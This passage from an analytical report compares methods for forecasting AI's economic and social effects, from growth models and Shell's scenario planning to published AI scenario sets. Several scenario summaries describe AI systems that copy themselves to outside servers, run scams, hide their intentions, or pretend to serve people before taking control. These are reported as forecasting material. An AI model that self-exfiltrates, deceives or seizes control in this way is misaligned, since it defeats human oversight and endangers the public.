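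We can compare the assumed pace of adoption with the Census survey of firms. All three cases start in mid-2026 with AI doing 10 percent of the work it can affect. On a logistic curve, reaching 20, 40 or 60 percent by 2030 requires rates of 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74 a year. The Census figures gave a rate of 0.38 for the share of firms using AI, which is between the modest and substantial cases. The extreme case needs roughly twice that pace, even though the share of work done with AI should rise more slowly than the share of firms using it.

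The 15 percent growth rate is also temporary. It occurs because AI takes over tasks unusually quickly around 2029. If $m$, $d$ and $a$ then stopped rising, growth in the model would soon return to a little over 2 percent, although GDP would stay higher.

The model's elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so its economy has a ceiling like the one above. Before AI, cognitive work accounts for about 37 percent of spending. If this work became free while everything else stayed fixed, output would rise by only 60 percent. If capital could also expand without limit and only manual and other non-cognitive labour stayed fixed, output could rise about 4.4-fold. Robots would weaken this limit, which is one reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

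Faster research adds little by 2030. In the extreme case, a larger economy spends about a third more on research, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent. But ideas take decades to accumulate, and in 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher than without AI. This doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop, because research in Korinek and colleagues' model makes workers more productive but does not make AI better. Any AI self-improvement must be included in the assumed values of $m$ and $a$. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development would need to estimate that path separately and use it as an input.

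Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three cases. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public what they expected. The median forecast in each group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, close to the modest case, even though each group's median respondent also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Better evidence on adoption and bottlenecks may therefore improve a GDP forecast more than a better capability curve would.

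### Varying the assumptions

The usual way to test a model is to change one assumption at a time. This shows which numbers deserve more research, but it understates the range when assumptions multiply. In Korinek and colleagues' model, $m \times d \times a$ is 0.012 in the modest case. Raising $m$, $d$ and $a$ to their extreme values separately adds 0.018, 0.024 and 0.020. Adding these increases to the modest case gives 0.074, but raising all three at once gives 0.24.

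Assumptions also tend to move together, because firms will use AI more if it can do more tasks and saves more time on each. Forecasters often run the model thousands of times with random values for every assumption. If they draw each value independently, very fast and very slow outcomes will look too rare. The AI Futures Model reduces this problem by linking the settings for coding and research taste, so that simulations with fast progress in one tend to have it in the other.

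Varying a model's numbers will not reveal a driver that the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues had already run many simulations of their old model, but none included a shortage of computing power for experiments, and adding it delayed the median by about a year. Forecasters therefore also need to vary the equations, for example by adding a bottleneck or cutting a feedback loop, and to have outsiders try to break the model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that these outsiders be independent of the organisations whose future the model predicts. This also applies to Korinek and colleagues' model, because their paper comes from an institute that belongs to an AI developer. They have published the model's equations and an interactive version, which makes outside testing easier.

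## Building a set of scenarios

Some drivers are hard to put into equations, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a voter backlash against the technology. *Scenario planning* includes them by describing several different futures, mostly in words. The research group Convergence Analysis, which applies the method to AI, divides it into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. The choice of scenarios matters because a plan can do well in all of them and still fail if the set leaves out the future that would have exposed its weakness.

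### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn developed the method in the 1950s at RAND, where he studied how a nuclear war might start and unfold. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so he had no past data to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote out imaginary chains of events and looked for points where a different decision would change the outcome. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute, which later ran scenario exercises for large companies.

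Royal Dutch Shell was one of them. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson's study of the company's scenario archive, dates Shell's first exercise to 1967, under Kahn's direction at Hudson. It produced two main scenarios, one of growth and free trade and one of protectionism and government control. Pierre Wack, an economist from Shell's French company, took charge of the scenario work in 1971. In *Scenarios* (1985), he describes how he turned Kahn's idea into a planning method.

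Wack's main step was to separate uncertainties from *predetermined elements*, which are events that have already happened but whose effects have not arrived yet. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week later, so people in Benares can prepare while their river still looks normal.

Shell's planners saw that demand for imported oil was growing faster each year and that little spare production capacity remained. They sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much extra revenue they could usefully spend, and found none with both large reserves and a use for much more revenue. Saudi Arabia had the oil, but its government would have had to leave much of the money in banks, where inflation would erode it, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. A forecast extrapolated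 from past production would have missed this, because the producers' interests had not yet affected the data.

In September 1972, Shell's planners gave its top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the B family, the world had enough oil, and the planners wrote these scenarios partly to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of them required large discoveries in every oil province, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30 percent chance. If three provinces had independent chances, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent. The scenario also required producers willing to exhaust their reserves for their customers' benefit, and a world without wars or accidents, since there would be no spare capacity to cover them.

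The presentation impressed managers, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. So in 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain and asked when it would come. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo began that October.

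The planners correctly anticipated the disruption but got some important details wrong. Jefferson, an economist who joined the scenario team in January 1974, describes several of the errors below in his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022).

| Subject | What Shell's planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil supply | Disruption in 1975 (1972 scenarios) | Embargo in October 1973 |
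| Oil price | At most \$6.15 a barrel (January 1973 scenarios) | Official price of Saudi light crude reached \$11.65 in January 1974 |
| Nuclear power | A much larger share of energy in one 1971 scenario; Shell bought half of a reactor company in 1973 | Shell decided it couldn't build the reactor profitably and sold its half back in 1981 |
| Solar panels | Steeply falling costs, but no major impact before the early decades of the 21st century (1977 scenarios) | Both came true |

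Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with billions of dollars in gains, from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. This is the company's own claim, and we can't observe what Shell would have done without the scenarios. Andersson argues that management writers turned the episode into a myth. Wack places "the Rapids", the planners' name for the turbulent years ahead, in the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says the term first appeared in October 1974, a year after the embargo began. But Jefferson also cites a 38-page Shell paper from May 1973, before the embargo, that warned of a threat to industrial countries from the oil market.

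According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. That may be a fair account of its purpose, but it makes the method hard to judge, because supporters can credit it with anticipating the 1973 oil embargo and dismiss its errors about the oil price as a detail.

Shell also used its scenarios to persuade. Its planners presented them to the governments of oil-importing countries, and Andersson argues that the company used them to answer environmentalists and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, who both described oil as a limited resource. AI companies that publish scenarios may have similar motives.

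### Crossing two uncertainties

The quickest way to build a set of scenarios starts with a list of drivers. A group ranks them by importance and uncertainty, picks two of the highest-ranked, and describes two extremes for each. Combining the extremes gives four futures, and the group writes a story for each one. A workshop can do this in a day or two, and most people can keep four futures in mind.

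Wack's colleagues in France tried it in 1970, crossing the supply of natural gas, oil's main competitor, with the future of French oil regulation, which favoured national companies over Shell. The four scenarios helped them ask better questions but not make decisions. As Wack tells it, the exercise produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. These were presumably to expand if France opened its market and to hold back if it didn't, which Shell's managers already knew.

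Using only two uncertainties also leaves the others unspecified. Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 possible futures, and each cell of a two-by-two grid contains 16 of them. If a group crosses AI capability with adoption, the cell where both are high includes futures in which AI mostly helps workers and futures in which it replaces them. The writer has to pick one, and readers may never learn that there was a choice. Another group could start from the same six uncertainties, choose a different one of the 15 possible pairs, and get a different set of scenarios.

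The grid works best when the two drivers are independent. If adoption depends strongly on capability, the two cells that combine a high value with a low one describe unlikely futures. That leaves a fast scenario and a slow one, which the group could have written with a single driver.

### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists every combination of outcomes, removes those that make no sense and chooses from the rest. The UK's Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, used it in 2023 to build the first edition of its AI scenarios. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out the steps, to which more than 70 experts contributed:

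1. The team collected 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and the geopolitical context.
2. It described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations.
3. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help the team find five that were diverse and interesting.
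5. The team wrote a full story for each of the five, including the events that led up to 2030.

Five uncertainties form 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so step 3 involves 40 judgements. That is more than the 32 whole futures, but it is much easier to judge whether two outcomes fit together than whether five do. For larger sets, checking pairs also takes fewer judgements. Nine uncertainties require 144, compared with 512 for whole futures.

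Rejecting one combination of two outcomes removes 8 of the 32 futures, so as few as four rejections can leave 13. The method is therefore efficient but fragile, because one mistaken rejection removes a quarter of the futures.

The vote depends heavily on the experts' taste, since there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13. The experts were looking for variety rather than the most probable futures, so if three of the five scenarios included large job losses, that would not mean such losses had a 60 percent chance.

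Each extreme also combines several outcomes, which leaves out futures where only some of them occur. In the first edition, "controlled access" meant that large technology companies owned most leading models, that each model took more investment and computing power, and that chips, data and algorithms were in short supply. A future in which a few companies control models that are cheap to build fits neither extreme. GO-Science calls the two-way split unrealistic and added detail back at the end, but only after the team had discarded 27 of the 32 combinations.

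The 2026 edition separates labour displacement from adoption, which makes six uncertainties. Two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, but the Government Office for Science now scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$, too many to inspect one by one. It describes the overall method as unchanged, but with so many combinations, the choice of five scenarios must depend more on expert judgement. The scores are relative to the present, and even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than today's.

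The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used the same method on a larger grid. Its staff started with 25 drivers and kept nine, dropping those that mostly caused or followed from the others. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, ruled out some pairs and triplets of answers, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

CFG dropped job losses from its list of uncertainties because it expected them to depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK team treated them as a separate uncertainty. This seems better for economic policy because capability alone is a poor guide to when work will change, as it was with the electric motor.

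CFG's write-up also shows how a consistency check can go wrong. It defines a "narrow" US lead over China as less than one year in its list of drivers, but as at least one year when it rejects a triplet containing that driver. That rejection removes 64 of the 512 futures. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. This is reasonable in a planning tool, but readers who don't know about it could wrongly conclude that open models always lead to misuse.

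### Cross-impact analysis

A consistency check classes two outcomes as either compatible or incompatible, but one outcome usually makes another more or less likely. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised *cross-impact analysis* in 1966 to quantify these links. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then estimate it again assuming that one of the other events has happened.

Let A be the event that AI can do most remote office work by 2030, and B the event that a country employs fewer office workers in 2030 than today. Suppose an expert says that $P(A) = 0.3$, $P(B) = 0.4$ and $P(B \mid A) = 0.9$, where the last is the probability of B if A happens. These three numbers determine the probability of B if A does *not* happen:

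$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

$$0.4 = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times P(B \mid \text{not } A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(B \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{0.13}{0.7} \approx 0.19$$

The expert is therefore committed to a 19 percent chance that office employment falls even if AI doesn't get that far. If this seems too low, because a recession could also cut jobs, one of the other numbers has to change. Raising the 19 percent to 30 percent, for example, would raise $P(B)$ from 0.40 to 0.48.

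The original numbers also give a probability for each of the four futures.

| | Office employment falls | It doesn't fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most remote office work | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| It can't | 13% | 57% | 70% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

A planner with room for only three scenarios could reasonably leave out the one with a 3 percent chance. If the two events were independent, that scenario would have an 18 percent chance and be harder to leave out.

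The calculation can also expose inconsistent estimates. If the expert had put $P(A)$ at 0.6 and kept the other two numbers, the probability of A and B both happening would be 54 percent, more than the 40 percent for B overall. But checking pairs won't catch every mistake. Someone might give each of three companies a 40 percent chance of being the first to build AGI. Any two are compatible, but all three add up to 120 percent.

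Six events require 30 conditional estimates, and nine require 72, so experts may tire and start guessing. The estimates also measure association rather than cause. Cheaper computing might make AI more capable and, separately, help firms automate office work with ordinary software. In that case, a law that held back AI would protect fewer jobs than the estimates suggest.

### Writing one story, period by period

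The procedures above mainly produce descriptions of the world at a single date, and forecasters have to work out afterwards how it got there. A forecaster can instead start from the present, write what happens in the next few months, and then ask what would follow.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process started again. The scenario draws on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the parts of governments and companies. The first ending was written without a particular outcome in mind, and a more hopeful alternative that branches off from the same story was added afterwards.

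Writing a scenario in chronological order forces the author to get the timing right. A chip factory that starts construction in one year can't supply the next year's training runs, and a company can't react to a theft before discovering it. A grid of outcomes for 2030 can easily hide such problems. A dated story is also easier to compare with events as they happen.

The main disadvantage is that one story follows only one path, and a different choice early on could change everything after it. Extra detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. CFG reduced the first problem by drafting each scenario year by year and having several share an opening, then diverge after a particular event. Such an event can serve as a *signpost*, which is something observable, named in advance, that would favour one scenario over others.

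### Backcasting

*Backcasting* starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would produce it. John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for energy policy, and *AI 2040* applies the method to AI. GO-Science recommends that governments use backcasting alongside its scenarios. Those scenarios deliberately leave out largely favourable futures, so officials who want to aim for one have to describe it themselves.

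Backcasting is useful for finding deadlines. Suppose an education ministry wants to retrain 200,000 office workers by the end of 2035. The course takes two years, and colleges can accept 40,000 students each January. The ministry needs five intakes, and the last must start in January 2034, so the first must start in January 2030. If hiring teachers and designing the course takes another two years, the ministry has to commit the money by January 2028. Waiting until 2030 to see how AI affects employment would leave time for only three intakes, or 120,000 people.

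The method doesn't show how likely success is. A ministry controls its own college places, but a good outcome for AI may depend on rival companies and foreign governments. A plan can look complete even though one step requires somebody to act against their own interests. It helps to write down who has to act at each step and what they would gain, then test the plan against scenarios in which they refuse.

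### Evidence that scenarios change judgement

Much of the support for scenario planning comes from case studies like Shell's, but researchers have also run some experiments. In a 1993 *Strategic Management Journal* article, Paul Schoemaker reported that management students who were asked for ranges they thought would contain the true values of uncertain quantities gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so this was probably an improvement, although the wider ranges weren't necessarily centered any closer to the true values.

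Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with other strategic planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They measured *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. The full scenario process reduced this bias and improved the students' decisions, as measured in the study.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-range investments. After considering an investment in a scenario, the experts tended to view it more favourably if it was useful in that scenario and less favourably if it wasn't. Those who worked with several scenarios moved towards more flexible investments.

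This result suggests that a scenario can influence a decision even when nobody has shown that it is likely, so whoever chooses the scenarios has some power over that decision. This is a good reason to show decision-makers several scenarios and to be wary of planning around a single vivid one.

These experiments measured judgements, not how decisions turned out years later. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) follows Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016. Shell's scenarios missed some major developments there, but we can't tell from one company's history whether it would have invested better or worse without the scenarios.

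### Common faults

Many scenario sets contain a good future, a bad one and one in the middle. Readers are likely to treat the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others. Such sets often vary only one driver, as in Wack's example of an oil price of either \$20 or \$40 a barrel, so they are little more than a trend line with an error range. It is better to write scenarios that differ in kind. For example, a future with brilliant but scarce AI and one with mediocre but widespread AI call for different preparations, and neither is a middle case.

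Comparing scenarios won't reveal an assumption they all share. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, although legal or cultural barriers could prevent this. Shell's scenarios had a more serious gap. Andersson found almost nothing in the archive about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide's effect on the atmosphere until the late 1980s. One way to find such gaps is to list everything that stays the same across the scenarios and ask an outsider which items could change.

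Sets also tend to contain too few surprises, partly because the people building them remove whatever seems implausible. A crude remedy is to double the most extreme number and ask what would happen. Doubling Shell's highest oil price would have given \$12.30, close to the actual price a year later. Outside reviewers can also help. CFG assumed an AI arms race would lead to open conflict until its experts suggested that it could also settle into a long stand-off, so it wrote both endings. However, Wack always included a surprise-free scenario, even though such futures rarely happen, because managers may reject a set made up only of surprises, in which they can't recognise their own expectations.

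The last common fault is to leave out how governments and other people will respond. The UK scenarios exclude new UK policy on purpose, though GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. They are therefore useful for testing policies but would make a poor forecast. A forecast should include the likely responses, which should be strongest in the worst futures. A scenario with several serious AI accidents and no change in how companies or governments behave would be hard to believe, given that OpenAI paused training after its incidents in 2026.

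## Comparing published scenario sets for AI

Forecasters who can't spend months building their own scenarios can use published ones. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four speeds of AI progress. The Government Office for Science offers UK policymakers five futures, and CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one story with two endings. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by several of the same people, describes a policy plan and what might follow if governments adopted it.

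| | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science | CFG | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI Futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Mid-2030 | 2030, with short outlooks to 2040 | 2029 or 2032 | About 2030 | 2040 |
| Drivers varied | Pace of capability | Capability and five other uncertainties | Speed of AI-driven research; how concentrated development is | Whether the leading developer slows down | US policy, in one main plan and four alternatives |
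| Held fixed | Which abilities improve fastest, except in variants | No new UK policy | Each scenario's opening, up to where its endings split | Fast automation of AI research | The US and China agree on a deal |
| AI-driven research | One cause of the fastest path | Partial at the two slower paces, full at the fastest | Separates fast from gradual scenarios | Main cause of progress | Public, and deliberately slowed |
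| Role of government | One possible cause of a faster or slower pace | Other governments act | Ranges from treaties to secret military projects | Helps decide whether to slow down | Negotiates and enforces the deal |
| Probabilities | None | None | None | None for the endings; 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI | None; the plan is a recommendation |

### Four speeds of progress

The scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues differ mainly in how quickly the best AI systems improve. In Progress Stalls, the systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, although companies keep finding new uses for them. In Progress Slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it can complete many month-long professional projects on a computer with only general directions. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive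 work, while robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

Each of the four scenarios has a historical precedent. Airliner speeds levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after its best decades, computer chips improved steadily for half a century, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. These precedents don't show which pattern AI will follow.

The scenarios also include 50 percent time horizons. For software, Hobbs and colleagues start from an early METR doubling time of seven months, then change the pace. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation starting from two hours in late 2025.

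| Scenario | Assumed pace | Published task length, mid-2030 | Recalculated, in hours | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4 | Half a day |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | about 50 | Just over a week |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | about 570 | 14 weeks |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | about 130,000 | 65 years |

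The published figures match this calculation only if a "day" means 24 hours of work, so a reader who assumes eight-hour days will underestimate the middle two scenarios by a factor of three. "Over a month" also doesn't show how far apart the two fastest scenarios are. The accelerating curve, a type that titotal criticised in the *AI 2027* timeline model, becomes infinite in 2031 from this starting point.

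AI has already passed the lowest of these levels, since METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long software tasks, it's already close to the Progress Slows level for mid-2030. Progress could still stall, but anyone planning for that should start from a higher level than the paper does.

The pace of AI progress also has several possible causes. Hobbs and colleagues note that progress could stall because of technical limits, falling investment, public caution or government policy, but they put all of these in one scenario. Planners need to know the cause of a stall because firms can spend years learning to use existing AI if researchers hit a technical limit, but may stop using it if voters turn against AI.

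Eight variants partly make up for this by letting some abilities improve faster than others. Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, systems become more creative and better at checking their own work, but still can't reliably learn from experience. These systems score 2 for social interaction, compared with 3 in Progress Slows, because they can't remember the people they deal with. A care service might therefore find AI less useful in this future than in one where overall progress was slower.

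### The same AI in different societies

The UK Government Office for Science groups its scenarios by how quickly AI capabilities advance. At the slowest pace, AI can complete software tasks that take an expert days. At the middle pace, it can handle projects of a month or longer, and at the fastest, it can pursue goals over any length of time. These paces correspond roughly to the OECD's three faster scenarios, so none of the UK scenarios has AI progress stalling.

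Five other uncertainties separate futures with the same AI. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and does little serious harm. A high score for labour displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
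|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and the two scenarios end up with almost the same AI. The main difference is the quality of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. In Open Frontier, these are nearly as good as the best private models, so firms adapt them cheaply and lay off more staff. Criminals can also remove the safeguards, and attacks generally outpace defences.

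But open models can't fully explain why Open Frontier has more job losses than Slow Burn. Slow Burn also has affordable AI and a shrinking gap between open and private models. Public opposition to AI is much stronger in Slow Burn, where populist parties campaign against it, and this deters some organisations from using it.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ more sharply, although their descriptions of AI's abilities are nearly identical. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, legal rules, social expectations and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year.

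In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a human one, and two US companies supply the leading systems. Starting in 2029, firms quickly automate many remote jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels. The outcomes in this pair of scenarios depend mostly on an assumption about how scarce and expensive it is to run capable AI, which a forecast of the best system's abilities would leave out.

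Mass displacement affects growth differently across the set. In Transformation Economy, falling wages reduce consumer spending and profits flow overseas, which cancels almost all of the expected growth. In Take-Off, even more people lose their jobs, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing rapidly. The US model by Korinek and colleagues also combines high unemployment with fast growth. Whether UK growth survives mass displacement therefore depends largely on who owns the AI and where they spend the profits.

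In this scenario set, the other drivers affect displacement scores at least as much as capability does. The average score rises from 2 to 3 between the slowest pace and the middle one, but the two scenarios within each pace differ by 2 points. These scores are the scenario writers' own judgements, not independent evidence about the economy.

The set is less informative about very fast progress because only Take-Off covers it. That scenario combines the highest capability score with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Its AI has concealed goals and controls critical systems, while governments in an arms race dismiss warnings, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from the speed of progress and how much from the arms race.

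### Ten endings

CFG fills that gap with three fast scenarios in which governments behave differently. It also splits each of its five scenarios into two endings.

| Scenario | Assumption that does most of the work | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Developers run out of good training data | A bright winter: a last giant training run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap, specialised tools spread | Decentralised mayhem: the run succeeds, people remove the safeguards from a rival open model, and cybercrime surges |
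| Big AI | Only a few US companies can afford to compete | The agent economy: a European company catches up in most popular uses, so customers have a choice | Silicon blackmail: Europe has no good alternative when US companies suspend their services |
| Diplomacy | A public AI incident pushes governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia: researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and a treaty creates licences for advanced systems | Unstable pause: safety research falls behind, and the US and China start to loosen their restrictions |
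| Arms race | Neither the US nor China can check what the other is doing | Hot war: China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces escalate the conflict | Multipolar world: a blockade leads to a nuclear stand-off, then an uneasy truce with outside monitors |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | The cognitive revolution: AI creates abundance and takes a large part in government | Loss of control: AI only pretended to serve people |

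Plateau's two endings depend on whether one company's training run succeeds. The run uses five times as much computing power as anyone has publicly used before. In the first ending it fails, and AI becomes an ordinary product. In the second it succeeds, a rival matches the result within four months with an open model, and a group breaks that model's safeguards in December 2027. Because the second ending includes a jump in capability, only the first is suitable as a slow-progress scenario.

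Diplomacy starts with an AI agent called Nova that copies itself to rented servers, runs scams and collects about \$140,000 before anyone stops it. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. The US and China later agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both allow development to continue in private.

In Unstable pause, this agreement weakens the safety research it was meant to allow time for. Researchers outside the US can no longer study the strongest American systems and must test their ideas on weaker models that may be unable to hide deception. Meanwhile, developers adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. In Licensed utopia, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in October 2029. Both endings include the same incident and agreement, so whether diplomacy succeeds depends largely on a technical discovery.

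The UK's Take-Off also includes a report that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the warning changes nothing. Nova's theft had public victims and journalists investigated it, whereas the evidence in Take-Off is a leaked memo, the system hides its intentions well, and the people in charge are afraid of falling behind. OpenAI's pauses after its incidents in 2026 suggest that a company may slow down for weeks after a warning, but they are weak evidence about whether rival governments would accept limits for years.

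CFG varies more than one driver, since Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off all have rapid AI-driven research but lead to different relations between states. However, many things change at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Diplomacy, for example, has a public incident, strong popular concern and an active UK safety institute, and we can't tell which of them the cooperation depends on.

### A forecast and a plan

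Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, so they wrote a story with dates and numbers that people could later check. In it, a fictional US company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2027, its staff find evidence that their most advanced system is working against them.

In the race ending, the company keeps using the system, and the system's successors take control and eventually kill humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts the system and builds models whose reasoning people can follow. Those models remain under control, but they leave a small group of officials and executives with enormous power. AI Futures describes this concentration of power as irreversible.

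The main driver is fast automation of AI research, which produces the dangerous system within about two years and leaves people only months to respond. The small lead also matters, because a company that is three months ahead can't pause for six without risking its position. The second driver is the decision whether to slow down, which comes late in the story and determines the ending.

The title of "AI 2027" also misled some readers about timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less, but still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 well below half.

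AI Futures starts from government policy instead. In Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must make all their AI research public, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The US and China also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence that puts their computing power at risk.

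Plan A presents its adoption as a recommendation that is not expected to be followed, but it presents the effects of adoption as predictions. The scenario is therefore a projection with a very demanding condition. Above all, two rival governments must reach a deal and detect any serious cheating. In CFG's Arms race, the US refuses China's July 2028 proposal to pause military AI because neither side could verify the pause.

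Publishing all research would avoid the problem in Unstable pause, where outsiders can't study the strongest systems. But it would also help anyone running a secret project, so the plan needs inspectors who can find hidden data centres.

AI Futures defends writing policy as scenarios by appealing to what it calls *scenario scrutiny*. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, because the difficult parts of the story expose weaknesses in the policy. This is a useful test, but a policy's supporters can choose convenient events whenever the plan gets into trouble. The test would be more demanding if a critic of the plan decided what the other governments did in the story.

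### Beyond 2040

None of these five sets covers society past 2040, but *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, runs to 2050. Its three scenarios differ mainly in whether governments prepare for AGI's effect on jobs. In one, they fail to prepare, and unemployment in the 2030s leads to political turmoil. In another, they phase in a basic income and help people work for themselves. The third mixes successes and failures. The set predates modern language models, and it gives governments much more control over the outcome than *AI 2027* does.

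In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumed that brain emulation would arrive before any other AI could do most human work. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The resulting "em" would think and behave like the person scanned, and anyone with the file and enough hardware could copy it. Hanson then worked out the consequences using standard economics.

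The central argument is that copying ems would push wages down to roughly the cost of running one. Suppose running an em costs \$1 an hour and its work earns \$5. Its owner can gain \$4 an hour by making another copy, and so can everyone else. As copies multiply, they compete for work until the wage falls close to \$1. People can't live on that, so they lose almost all paid work and depend on investments, pensions or charity.

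Hanson expected the em economy to double about every month, in line with his earlier argument about growth modes. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A retired person with \$10,000 in assets that grew as fast as the economy would have about \$41 million a year later, while someone with no assets would still have nothing. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, so one or two calendar years would feel like one or two thousand to it.

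Events since 2016 have weakened Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, which left plenty of time for brain emulation to come first. Language models have made that estimate look much too slow, and the whole book relied partly on it.

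The wage argument also applies to other kinds of AI, provided they can do a worker's whole job and owners can copy them cheaply. If people still have to do part of the job, or computing power is scarce, wages need not fall to the cost of running the AI. Hanson's detailed predictions about how ems would live and organise themselves are harder to apply to other AI, because they depend on ems having human minds.

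Another objection is that people who own valuable assets but do no useful work would be easy to rob. Hanson replied that societies rarely seize their pensioners' savings, and that ems would leave human property alone partly because they would rely on the same property laws to deal with one another. This reply is plausible if ems need a single legal system that protects everyone, but weaker if they can secure their own contracts while denying humans legal protection, or if the strongest AI systems are not like people at all.

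Ems that think a thousand times faster could also invent their own replacement within a few calendar months. Hanson accepted that something else would follow and limited his forecast to the em era. This limit is fair, but it means the book covers only a year or two of calendar time, even if that period is far in the future.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark listed 12 outcomes that might follow superintelligence. They differ mainly in who is in control and what happens to humans.

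| Who or what is in control | Tegmark's outcomes |
|---|---|
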